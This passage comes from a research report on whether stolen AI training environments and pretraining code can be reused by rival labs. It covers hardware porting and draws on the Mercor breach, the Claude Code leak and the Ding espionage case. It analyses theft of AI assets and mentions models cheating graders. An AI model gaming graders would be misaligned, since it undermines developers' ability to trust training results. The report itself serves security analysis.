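Sales to both American and Chinese labs would be an especially useful test of portability, since the two groups develop their training systems separately. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments "played a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6.

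Later reporting supports the general picture more than this particular claim. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarises two investigations. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, an estimate two entrepreneurs attributed to executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate covers all kinds of training data, with no separate figure for environments. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, linked nine vendors, including Surge, to work for Chinese labs. Its clearest case was Mercor, which sold software engineering environments to Alibaba, according to data ChinaTalk reviewed.

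The vendors have said little. Surge, Mercor, Turing and AfterQuery didn't answer King's request for comment for *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (2026). Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's chief executive has rejected accusations that the company helps Chinese clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Rejecting that accusation is different from denying sales to Chinese clients. Two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* say Mercor plans an office in Asia partly to win more Chinese model developers as clients.

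Mercor's Chinese business appears to be small so far. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk puts it at about 2% of second-quarter revenue. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, so 2% of one quarter is less than $13 million. AfterQuery gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers.

Some evidence also suggests that Chinese labs prefer to build their own environments. The American researcher Nathan Lambert visited several of these labs in 2026, including Moonshot and Z.ai. A summary of his *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (2026) lists building training data instead of buying it as one of six differences from Western labs. *The data industry is still immature*, which seems to draw on the same visits, gives poor vendor quality as the reason and adds that researchers spend a lot of time making environments by hand. These accounts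 are consistent with the reported sales, since a lab can build most of its environments and still buy some. The $500 million, split among six companies, is also modest by American standards, as Anthropic alone had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

None of this reporting shows that the same environment went to both an American and a Chinese lab. EconoTimes cites ChinaTalk as saying that vendors may adapt or reuse environments, and Forbes as describing standardised datasets that vendors can offer to many buyers. Adapting an environment could require anything from a new configuration file to new tasks.

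If Surge did sell environments to Z.ai, GLM-4.6 might have trained on similar products before Surge used it in the Corecraft experiment. In that case, it might have learned from the simulated shop more easily than a model unfamiliar with Surge's environments would.

### How buyers find out whether an environment works

Two Chinese articles, Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) and 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), describe labs that test each vendor's data rather than assume it will transfer. The labs run ablations, training with and without the data and comparing the results, and blacklist vendors whose data is messy or brings no gain.

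An ablation can fail because the environment was badly made, even if it was easy to move. Z Finance describes orders that pass through layers of subcontractors until about 5% of the data is carefully made and 95% is filler. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain about buggy copies of websites made quickly with AI. Such products would probably train a model badly in any stack.

A rival that stole a suite in use at a leading lab would avoid much of this waste, because the suite contains what the lab kept after its own tests. The rival could then run its own ablation to see whether the data also helps its model.

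Vendors and labs don't seem to have published how long it takes to connect a purchased environment, but a few indirect signs suggest it isn't a major expense. Testing vendors one at a time makes sense only if connecting each one's environments costs little compared with the training run. Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control and cheating by models as the main difficulties, and Barber and Denain don't list integration among the challenges. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, and the remaining third covers everything else, including its engineers' help with integration, other salaries and any profit. But Mercor's accounts wouldn't include work by the customer's own engineers, which could take days or months.

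### Help that comes with a purchase

A paying customer also gets help from people who know the environment. Mercor, for instance, runs about ten attempts by the model it wants to improve, scores them, and has AI systems and human reviewers check that the scores match the purpose of the task. This can reveal a grader that works for one model but misjudges another's unusual solutions. A thief would have to do the same checks without the experts who wrote the scoring guide. The thief could probably repair a broken container alone, but would find it harder to settle a disputed point of law in a legal task without a lawyer.

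Vendors' environments are also likely to be more self-contained than those a lab builds for itself. An outside company can't call its customer's private search index or product servers unless the customer gives it access, so it has to package its own replacements. A lab's engineers can use such systems directly, as Cursor does with its own back end.

One founder told Barber and Denain that labs have been moving substantially more environment work in-house, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own data team to rely less on vendors. The market is therefore a biased sample of the environments a rival might steal. The environments with the best record of working in several stacks are sold to anyone who pays, so a rival has the least reason to steal them. It has more reason to steal exclusive and in-house environments, but few outsiders have had to make those work.

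Where the theft happens could therefore matter as much as what the thief takes. Files stolen from a vendor that serves several labs would probably be easier to reuse than the same environments after one lab had built them into its own system, and the vendor's files might include instructions. The risk is real, since Mercor has already suffered a breach, which ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* discusses.

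## Pretraining code moved to new infrastructure: the comparison case

Pretraining code controls the chips and the network directly, so it is probably harder to move than an environment suite. Several companies have run such code on unfamiliar chips since 2025, and their reports give some idea of how much work that takes.

### What ties pretraining code to a cluster

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so much of the code coordinates thousands of chips. Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes the problem for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights take up 3.2 terabytes. The usual training method also stores a more precise copy of every weight and two running averages that determine how far to change it. At four bytes each, these add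 19.2 terabytes. The institute's Huawei Ascend processors have 64 gigabytes of memory each, so the weights, copies and averages alone would fill 350 of them.

The code therefore has to split the model, and the best split depends on the hardware. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a 718-billion-parameter model that Huawei trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Huawei cut large matrices into eight pieces, divided the layers among 16 groups of chips and spread each layer's 256 experts over 32 chips. It chose these numbers by simulating that cluster. A rival with more memory per chip or a slower network would probably want different ones.

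The pieces have to exchange results many times in every training step. When the Shenzhen institute profiled its training, communication took up 52% of the chips' working time. The fastest way to communicate depends on the wiring, as the AI company Zyphra found with AMD's MI300X chips. Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues (2025), in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform*, explain that each pair of chips in an AMD server has its own link of 64 gigabytes per second. If $n$ chips take part in an exchange, each has a bandwidth of

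$$B = (n-1) \times 64 \text{ gigabytes per second}$$

That is 448 with all eight chips but only 64 with two. An Nvidia server has a switch that gives each chip its full bandwidth regardless of how many take part, so code that splits a matrix between two chips can run well on an Nvidia server and badly on an AMD one. Zyphra's rule was to split work only across all eight chips in a server.

Each operation also needs a kernel, a small program written for one kind of chip. Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's in groups of 64. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a report from Meta and AMD, warns that a kernel written for groups of 32 will usually run on AMD after automatic translation, but probably slowly. Chips also differ in the number formats they support. Nvidia's B200 supports the TF32 format in hardware, while AMD's MI350X has to emulate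 it. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, had no native 8-bit floating point before the Ironwood generation, according to Google Cloud. A rival can emulate a missing format, which is slower, or train in a different one, which can affect the result.

The data loader has to give each chip the right text in a repeatable order, so that engineers can rerun the same steps to find a fault. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) expects the same random seed, data files and proportions of each kind of text to produce the same batch on every chip in every run.

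The code also has to handle machine failures. Google explains that when one machine fails, communication normally times out, every process exits, and the job restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. Each chip usually saves its own piece, so a cluster that splits the model differently can't load the checkpoint until someone rearranges the pieces. Zyphra built a separate service to do this rearranging. In reinforcement learning, by comparison, a crashed sandbox usually means losing one attempt.

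### What lower efficiency costs

A port that produces the right model can still be a failure if it wastes most of the hardware's capacity. Engineers measure this by utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs. Reflection counts the arithmetic needed as six operations per active parameter for each token. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% utilisation for pretraining on Nvidia's B300. The chip's peak is 2,250 trillion operations per second, so each one did about 470 trillion useful operations per second.

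If the price of a chip-hour and the amount of necessary arithmetic stay the same, then

$$\text{new cost} = \text{old cost} \times \frac{\text{old utilisation}}{\text{new utilisation}}$$

A run that costs $100 million at 40% utilisation would cost $160 million at 25% (100 × 40/25). With a fixed number of chips, a 60-day run would take 96 days. The new chips would have to be 37.5% cheaper for the same peak speed to make up the difference.

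Utilisation figures for different models are hard to compare. Reflection's figure on recent Nvidia chips was 21%, or 18% with the slow period after each restart included. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of 48.7% for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model and 23.5% for a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, both on Nvidia's H100 with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open training framework. So 25% on an unfamiliar chip doesn't by itself show that a port is poor. Comparing a team's first working version with its tuned version of the same model is more informative.

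### Five attempts on new chips

The best-known failed move is DeepSeek's, and insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) summarises the Financial Times report on it. *An efficient path to production AI* (Ryu, Kim and Kilaru, 2025) describes a successful move by Kakao, which runs South Korea's dominant messaging app.

| Developer | New chips | Kind of training | Efficiency | Result |
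|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, for its R2 model | Huawei Ascend | Stage not named | No figure | Failed |
| Huawei | Huawei Ascend | Pretraining | 18.9% at first, 30.0% after tuning | Succeeded |
| Shenzhen Loop Area Institute | Huawei Ascend | Continued pretraining and fine-tuning | 11.7% at first, 34.2% after tuning | Succeeded |
| Kakao | Google TPU | Pretraining | No figure | Succeeded |
| Meta | AMD MI350X | Mainly recommendation models | 101% of the speed on Nvidia's B200 | Succeeded |

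Three unnamed sources told the Financial Times that Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's after it released its R1 reasoning model in early 2025. Slashdot's *Dodgy Huawei Chips Nearly Sunk DeepSeek's Next-Gen R2 Model* says DeepSeek tried for months to train on the Ascend chips, with help from a team of Huawei engineers. It attributes the failure to unstable chips, slow connections between them and immature software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running the finished model).

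The quoted report refers only to R2's "training process". DeepSeek had made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model, so some of the trouble with R2 may have come during reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

More recent news is better for Huawei. DeepSeek previewed its V4 models in April 2026, and Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, report that on September 30 DeepSeek released Ascend support for six programming tools and libraries, including ones for matrix multiplication and communication between experts. In December, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend, but this code is for inference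 rather than training, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

DeepSeek now plans to pretrain its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to industry sources in Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026). It is reportedly aiming to use the Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). If the plan works, DeepSeek will have gone from the failed attempt to a full pretraining run in about two years, with Huawei's help and engineers who knew the code.

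**Huawei.** Huawei built its training system for Pangu Ultra MoE on Megatron and its own MindSpeed software. Utilisation rose by 58.7% over the first version. The relative gains at each stage correspond to roughly these levels:

| Change | Utilisation |
|---|---|
| First version | 18.9% |
| Recalculate some intermediate results, or move them to the servers' ordinary memory | 21.9% |
| Communicate and compute at the same time | 24.3% |
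| Reduce waiting for the servers' ordinary processors | 28.2% |
| Combine several operations into single kernels | 30.0% |

A run that cost $100 million at the final efficiency would have cost about $159 million at the initial efficiency. In Huawei's tests, the finished model roughly matched DeepSeek's R1, scoring 81.3% to R1's 79.8% on the mathematics competition AIME 2024 and 64.3% to R1's 65.9% on LiveCodeBench.

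Huawei had advantages a thief wouldn't. It makes the chips, and it chose the model's shape to suit them after considering about 10,000 configurations. In its simulations, a version with 61 layers trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66. Someone porting a stolen system for an existing model can't change the number of layers without changing the model.

The **Shenzhen Loop Area Institute** was closer to a thief's position, because it took on a model that DeepSeek had designed. In June 2026, Shenzhen's government announced that a 1,000-chip Ascend cluster had been used to further train a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The institute's own report, probably on the same project, starts from a public recipe that ran at 11.67% utilisation. Tuning raised this to 34.22%,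 which cut the chip time needed for a given amount of training by almost two thirds.

Part of DeepSeek's unusual attention mechanism took about 17% of computing time, more than any other operation. Matrix multiplication already ran close to the chip's limits, but this operation mostly moved data and left the arithmetic units idle. The most distinctive parts of a lab's model are likely to be the hardest to port because no chipmaker has yet tuned its libraries for them.

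Continued pretraining uses much the same software as pretraining from scratch, but it starts from already trained weights and is usually much shorter. So the institute's success doesn't show that the cluster could stay stable through a pretraining run from scratch.

Kakao had trained its models with Megatron-LM on GPUs until it neared its limits on power and money. It then switched to MaxText, Google's open framework for TPUs, instead of translating its own code. Its engineers made two main changes to MaxText. They added a way to vary the mix of web text, code and mathematics during training, and they changed how MaxText prepares token sequences to match their old system.

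Ryu and colleagues tested the new system by training a 2.1-billion-parameter model from scratch. It performed about as well as the GPU version at each stage. They don't say how long the move took. One of them is a product manager at Google, which sells the TPUs.

Other engineers' accounts suggest the switch is slower. *How to migrate From Nvidia GPU to Google TPU* (2026), by an engineer with three years' experience of the problem, concludes that the main work is moving to JAX, the programming library that TPUs are built around. In *Lessons from Two Years of TPU Training in Academia*, Tong and Zheng (2026) report that their university team spent thousands of hours debugging and tuning. That total covers all their TPU training over two years, so it doesn't show how long a single move takes.

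**Meta.** Zhang and colleagues give the most direct comparison between a simple port and a tuned one. An automatic tool translates most Nvidia code for AMD's chips with little manual work, and tuning then made training up to 1.5 times as fast. After tuning, AMD's MI350X trained a representative set of models about as fast as Nvidia's B200, but Meta limits each B200 to 750 watts for cooling reasons, while each MI350X gets 1,000. The models were mostly ones that recommend content, which the team considers harder to port than language models because their calculations are less uniform. Meta has also trained language models on more than 2,000 of the AMD chips, but hasn't published detailed results.

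Meta had used AMD chips for inference since 2024. It considers training harder because many chips must stay synchronized, training needs extra kernels to calculate how each weight should change, and researchers run too many trial models for engineers to tune each one. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, describes the same divide in China, where chipmakers have done well with inference but are struggling with training.

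### Similar clusters, open frameworks and coding agents

All five attempts involved unfamiliar chips. A rival that owned the same Nvidia chips as the victim would have a much easier job, because the kernels and number formats would work unchanged. It would still have to adjust the split for its number of chips and connect the code to its own storage and job scheduler. Kakao's later move from one generation of TPU to the next suggests how easy this can be, since its engineers changed a few settings and got 2.7 times the speed.

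A rival also needs less of the stolen code because much of it has a public equivalent. Huawei and Zyphra both built on Megatron, and Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* lists public libraries for checkpoints, data loading and fast kernels alongside MaxText. Any lab that could use stolen pretraining code probably already has a working system.

Some of the porting is almost automatic. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) moved the GPU code for a model that understands and generates images to Ascend, partly by importing one module that redirects Nvidia commands to Huawei's software. But it had to rebuild the fast path for the model's mixture-of-experts layers, because the original was a GPU kernel.

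A port also has to be maintained. Argonne keeps a modified copy of the public framework torchtitan for Intel chips, and it merged updates from the original 46 times in seven weeks. After each merge, it runs 50 training steps and checks that the error, the size of the weight changes and the peak memory exactly match the previous version. A thief could avoid this work by never updating the stolen code, but would then miss later improvements.

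Coding agents now do much of this work. At Meta, they compile translated code, read the error messages and correct it until it builds. If AMD has no equivalent of an Nvidia library, the agents can write a substitute. Google Cloud estimates that large organisations would need hundreds or even thousands of engineer-years to move thousands of models by hand from TensorFlow, an older Google library, to JAX. It describes using AI to shorten the job.

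In ForgeTrain, He and colleagues had agents build a complete training program from an empty folder for each of seven combinations of model and chip. All seven programs were faster than the established framework, by 5% to 9% for ordinary models on Nvidia's H100 and by 15.5% and 33.2% for the two models on Ascend, where the existing software apparently had more room for improvement. One program overtook Megatron-LM after about ten hours and peaked two to three days later. It raised utilisation from 40.3% to 41.66%, which would save about $3.3 million on a $100 million run.

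The agents' programs also trained models properly. For a one-billion-parameter model on Ascend, the final error was 1.3227 with one program and 1.3226 with the other. However, the largest model had only 16 billion parameters, and the long training runs used at most 32 chips. Failures and slow connections matter much more with thousands of chips.

The agents also depended on a working original, as a parity experiment does. They had to reproduce the established framework's intermediate results bit for bit before trying to make anything faster. A rival that moved stolen Nvidia code to Ascend couldn't expect an exact match, because the two chips' kernels round and add numbers differently. It would have to look for errors in the loss curve, the record of how prediction error falls during training. Some errors show up there only after a long run.

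### Taking the ideas without the code

A rival may learn a lot from stolen pretraining code without running it. Some of the most useful findings in such code can be stated in a sentence. In experiments with a 20-billion-parameter model, Huawei found that 256 experts worked clearly better than 64 or 128 and that 512 brought little further improvement. It also found that discarding tokens when an expert is overloaded speeds up training but makes the model worse, and that larger models discard more of them. A lab could use both results on any chip without repeating the experiments.

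Methods for speeding up training can depend on hardware as much as code does. DeepSeek has published DualPipe, a schedule that overlaps communication between experts with computation. The Shenzhen institute considered a version of it for DeepSeek's own model but decided against it, because communication between experts was only 14.5% of all communication on Ascend and the schedule would have needed more memory than the chips had to spare. Huawei also chose a different schedule for Pangu, partly because of DualPipe's memory use.

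Environments contain ideas too. A rival that never got a stolen suite running could still read the tasks and scoring guides, see which skills the victim was training and write its own versions.

### The same comparison for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning trainer has to split the model, communicate and save checkpoints in much the same way as pretraining code. *SLAI T-Rex* notes that most work on further training of large mixture-of-experts models is still closely tied to Nvidia's software or Google's TPUs.

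The sampler also depends on the chips. The Ascend version of vLLM, a widely used open program for generating text, is a separate codebase that replaces large parts of the original and supports only some of its features, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026). Number formats cause trouble here too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stores its experts' weights in four bits, and *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) lists unpacking them among the main sources of overhead on older AMD chips.

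However, samplers can improve quickly. SemiAnalysis found that V4 ran poorly on AMD chips in the first days after release, but AMD's engineers made it much faster within a month. One of Nvidia's own inference programs also had trouble with V4 at first, so a new model can cause problems even on familiar chips.

A lab that changes chips has to port both programs and get them to agree again on the probability of each token. Mechanize estimates that compute costs $2,400 per task. If utilisation fell in the same proportion as in the $100 million example, that cost would rise to $3,840, even though the task itself would not change.

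Environments mostly run on ordinary processors, so the choice of AI chip hardly affects them. The DeepChem container would start, run its test and return a score in the same way whether the model runs on Nvidia or Ascend chips. Exceptions include tasks that need an AI chip, such as writing a faster kernel for Nvidia's H100. A container image built for one type of ordinary processor may also fail on another.

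| | Pretraining code | Trainer and sampler | Environment suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chips, different cluster | Adjust the split, storage and recovery | The same, for two programs | Write adapters and replace missing services |
| Different AI chips | Replace kernels and retune communication | The same, for two programs | Usually no extra work |
| Effect of one fault | Can stop or spoil the whole run | Can stop or spoil the whole run | Often limited to some tasks, which the rival can drop |
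| Main check | Long training runs against a reference | Compare the two programs' probabilities, then train | Reference solutions, old attempts or a parity experiment |
| Public substitutes | Megatron-LM, MaxText | Several open frameworks | Many public tasks, but not the victim's own |

None of these studies measures both kinds of port on one scale. Reports on pretraining code give utilisation, while those on porting environments give differences in scores and the price of a coding agent. Comparing a fifteen-point loss of utilisation with a two-point difference in pass rates requires knowing how each affects the finished model and what it costs to fix. Most published accounts of moves to new chips also describe successes, and few include how many engineers worked on the move or for how long.

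If the rival uses different AI chips, the evidence clearly favours environments as more portable than pretraining code. The evidence is less clear when both labs have similar Nvidia clusters, because a complete copy of the victim's pretraining code might run after modest changes, while an environment suite with missing services could take longer to repair.

A rival would have less use for stolen pretraining code than for stolen environments. It can add the environments to its existing training stack and try them one at a time. To use the pretraining code as a whole, it would have to replace a system its engineers understand with one they don't, then trust the new system with a run that could cost $100 million.

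## Breaches and leaks: what was taken and whether anyone used it

Three public incidents come fairly close to the theft of an environment suite. In March 2026, hackers stole data from Mercor, a vendor that pays experts to write tasks. In the same month, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding harness, Claude Code. In the third case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied internal documents about the company's AI supercomputers in 2022 and 2023, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

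| Material | Mercor | Claude Code | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Possible, unconfirmed | None reported | None reported |
| Graders | Possible, unconfirmed | None reported | None reported |
| Sandboxes | Unknown | None reported | None reported |
| Harness | Unknown | Full source code | None reported |
| Infrastructure code | Code for Mercor's own platform, according to the hackers | None reported | None reported, but the documents describe it |
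| Documents | Apparent Slack messages and internal tickets | None reported | 1,255 documents |

### The Mercor breach

Mercor has confirmed much less than the hackers claim. It told Fortune on April 2 that it was "one of thousands of companies" hit through malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI services, and that outside experts were investigating. An extortion gang called Lapsus$ said it had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor didn't answer specific questions about the gang's claim. The gang posted samples that appeared to contain Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan doesn't mention any tasks or graders in the samples, but does mention unconfirmed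 reports that customers' datasets had leaked.

A breakdown of the total also comes from the hackers: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte database and about three terabytes of stored files. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes the stored files as video interviews and identity documents, and presents the four-terabyte total as Mercor's own finding. VPNCentral's *Mercor confirms cyberattack tied to LiteLLM compromise* lists both the total and the breakdown as unverified, which seems the safer reading.

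The three parts of the claimed breakdown already add up to 4.15 terabytes without a separate category for customers' tasks, so any tasks would have to be among the stored files or mixed in with the source code. They could well be in the source code. At 50 bytes a line, 939 gigabytes of pure code would be almost 19 billion lines, far more than a company founded in 2023 could plausibly have written. If the figure is right, most of that "source code" must be something else, such as data files, container images or old versions.

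The total also limits what the hackers could have. DeepSeek's sandboxes used about 134 terabytes of base images and task workspaces in one week. Four terabytes, most of it apparently video, couldn't contain a library of that size, but it could easily contain build recipes, written tasks and scoring guides, which take up little space.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, as a spokesman confirmed in an April news report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether its proprietary training data had leaked, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Both companies evidently thought Mercor might have held something sensitive, but there is no public account of what either of them found. Pausing work during an investigation is also an easy precaution, so Meta's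 pause is weak evidence of what the files contained.

Mercor later acknowledged that the breach had exposed client information, according to the cybersecurity news site teiss, but said the effect on customer data was limited because many customers operate on their own platforms instead of Mercor's. It also said that the breach affected sensitive information for "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. According to a lawsuit, more than 40,000 people were exposed. That would be under 1% of five million, but it could still involve a great deal of data.

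If experts write tasks directly on a lab's platform, Mercor may never have held the finished tasks or their containers, and a thief at the vendor would find mostly instructions and staffing records. But this applies to "many" customers, not all. Mercor also owns the ready-made collections it sells to several labs and its copies of Salesforce and Microsoft 365, which it presumably keeps on its own systems. No information made public since the breach establishes whether the hackers got them.

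ChinaTalk argues that labs close behind the leaders, especially in China, "will surely try to access" the data. Its main evidence is that Anthropic has accused Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek of training on Claude's answers on a large scale. It also says that the contents of the leak are unknown, including how much was annotated data or trade secrets rather than information about the experts. If true, the accusation is decent evidence of motive, but weaker evidence that these labs could use stolen environments, because a model's answers are plain text that a lab can train on without a sandbox or grader.

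The alleged price was $1 million for non-exclusive use. ChinaTalk considers this a very good deal, since Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. At the typical $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 million would buy 500 to 5,000 tasks from a vendor, so the files would be worth the price if they held a few thousand usable tasks. But the low price isn't evidence that they held that many. The seller may have hoped to sell the same files many times, or may have found little in them besides interviews and passports.

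No one has published results for Mercor's data on any of the four tests of portability. If the hackers did get written tasks and scoring guides, running them would take little work, since many such tasks need no container. The scores would depend on which model the buyer used as a judge. Whether training on the tasks improved the buyer's model would depend on how well tasks written for another lab's model suited the buyer's. Scale would hardly be a problem with a few thousand tasks.

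Some of the stolen material could be useful without passing any of these tests. The Next Web suggests that the breach may have exposed how labs select data, instruct their labellers and plan their training, though this is also unconfirmed. A rival could read the labellers' instructions and write its own tasks to match, without needing an adapter.

Halborn, a security company, suggests that the breach is connected to unauthorized use of Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release. If so, someone used information from the breach to access a finished model, which doesn't show whether environments can be moved between training stacks.

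### The Claude Code leak

Before releasing a program, companies usually run its source files through a tool that makes them compact and hard to read. A source map reverses this so that the company's own engineers can trace errors. Anthropic included one by mistake in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, and the security researcher Chaofan Shou found it on March 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The 59.8-megabyte map let anyone reconstruct about 512,000 lines of code. TechSpot reports that the code included the command-line program and the orchestration layer, which manages the model's conversation and tools.

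Outsiders got a complete working harness from Anthropic. The leak did not include model weights or customer data, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic’s Claude Code source code was exposed through an npm packaging mistake*, and nothing in the reports suggests that it included training tasks or graders.

The code spread within hours. InfoQ describes complete copies on GitHub the same day, and *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, counts more than 40,000 forks (copies that a GitHub user can make with one click) before Anthropic got the code taken down. Anthropic quickly lost control of the code, but most of the users who forked it may never have run it. Some people soon advertised their own builds of the program.

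VentureBeat calls the leak a "literal blueprint" for competitors, which may be fair for companies that sell coding agents. The leak probably mattered much less for training, because even without the source, anyone could already install Claude Code, run other companies' models in it (as Liu and Han did), and record its requests for a trainer.

The source code makes some of this easier. An engineer can read the harness's rules for shortening conversations instead of inferring them from recorded requests, and can also remove a tool, change a time limit or add support for a custom tool.

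Claude Code easily passes the first test of portability, since it runs on customers' ordinary computers and works with other companies' models. It can't be tested for scoring or improvement on its own, because a harness produces no reward without tasks and graders. A rival would need its own sampler and sandboxes to run it at scale.

No public report describes anyone training a model with the leaked source code. Such use would be hard to prove, because a model trained in a build of the leaked code would learn much the same behavior as one trained in the ordinary program, and a lab that used the code would have legal reasons not to disclose it.

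### The case against Linwei Ding

Ding copied text from internal Google documents into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. It identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets. They described Google's TPU and GPU systems, the software that lets the chips communicate and the software that combines thousands of them into one supercomputer. They also covered a custom network card, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. This hardware and software is roughly what makes pretraining code hard to move.

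Ding was also founding a company in China, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. At trial, prosecutors argued that the documents let him "skip huge parts of the design process", and his lawyer replied, "He never used them" (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026).

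The judge, Vince Chhabria, seems to have agreed with the defense on the question of use. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), Ding's sentencing memorandum cites Chhabria's earlier finding that Ding had built no product from the documents and seemed unable to launch the start-up. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

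The jury had convicted Ding on all 14 counts, but in August Chhabria threw out the seven for economic espionage. Those counts required proof that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and the evidence didn't show that. The seven convictions for stealing trade secrets stand, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

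The stolen files were PDFs, which can't be run, so the case never reached the first test of portability. To get a working copy, Ding would have needed chips, engineers to write the software the documents describe, and far more money than a company at that stage is likely to have. His failure is therefore weak evidence about what an established lab could do with the same documents. Such a lab could look in them for a better way to schedule jobs or connect chips and apply it to the machines it already owned, without rebuilding Google's supercomputer.

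Documents from an environment suite are more directly useful than documents describing a supercomputer, because a lab would still have to build the supercomputer, while a legal question with its scoring guide is already most of a task. If Ding had copied 1,255 such questions into his notes, a lab with a judge model could have started training on them after some reformatting.

### Why the absence of known cases proves little

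Since these cases, there have been no public reports of anyone taking a lab's environment code or reusing it for training. How strongly this suggests that no one has done so depends on how likely successful reuse is to become public.

All three incidents became known for reasons that wouldn't apply to a lab quietly training on a stolen suite. Lapsus$ needed publicity to extort Mercor or find buyers. Anthropic put its source map on a public server. Google locked Ding out after learning he had publicly presented his start-up to investors. His lawyers said more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he took, so a more discreet employee might have copied them without anyone noticing.

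A rival would run stolen environments on its own machines, where the victim can't observe them. Training on the outputs of another company's model is easier to detect, because it normally means sending that company a very large number of requests. Examining the rival's finished model wouldn't reveal much, since container images and test scripts don't become part of its weights. The victim could check whether the model did much better on the victim's private tasks than on new tasks of the same kind. But some vendors sell the same collections to several labs, so the rival may have bought those tasks legitimately.

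The effect can be put in a formula. Let $r$ be the probability, before considering the lack of public cases, that some rival has successfully trained on stolen environments. Let $d$ be the probability that such a success would be public by now. If nothing has come out, and ignoring false reports, the probability that it has happened becomes

$$\frac{r(1-d)}{1-rd}$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that $r$ is 30%:

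| Chance that a success would be public | Probability of reuse, given that none is public |
|---|---|
| 5% | 28.9% |
| 50% | 17.6% |
| 90% | 4.1% |

The first row is probably closest to reality, and there the lack of public cases barely changes the estimate.

A lab that stole a suite, couldn't get sensible scores from the graders and gave up would have no more reason to tell anyone than a lab that succeeded. So the lack of reports isn't evidence that environments are hard to move, or that labs are already using stolen ones.

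The accounts that become public come mostly from people with something at stake. Lapsus$ had data to sell, Mercor was facing a class action when it called the damage limited, and Ding's prosecutors wanted to show that the secrets were valuable. Investigators also may not need to find out whether stolen files work elsewhere. A breached company mainly has to establish whose information leaked and how the attackers got in. Prosecutors can win a trade secrets case without showing that the defendant built anything, as they did against Ding.
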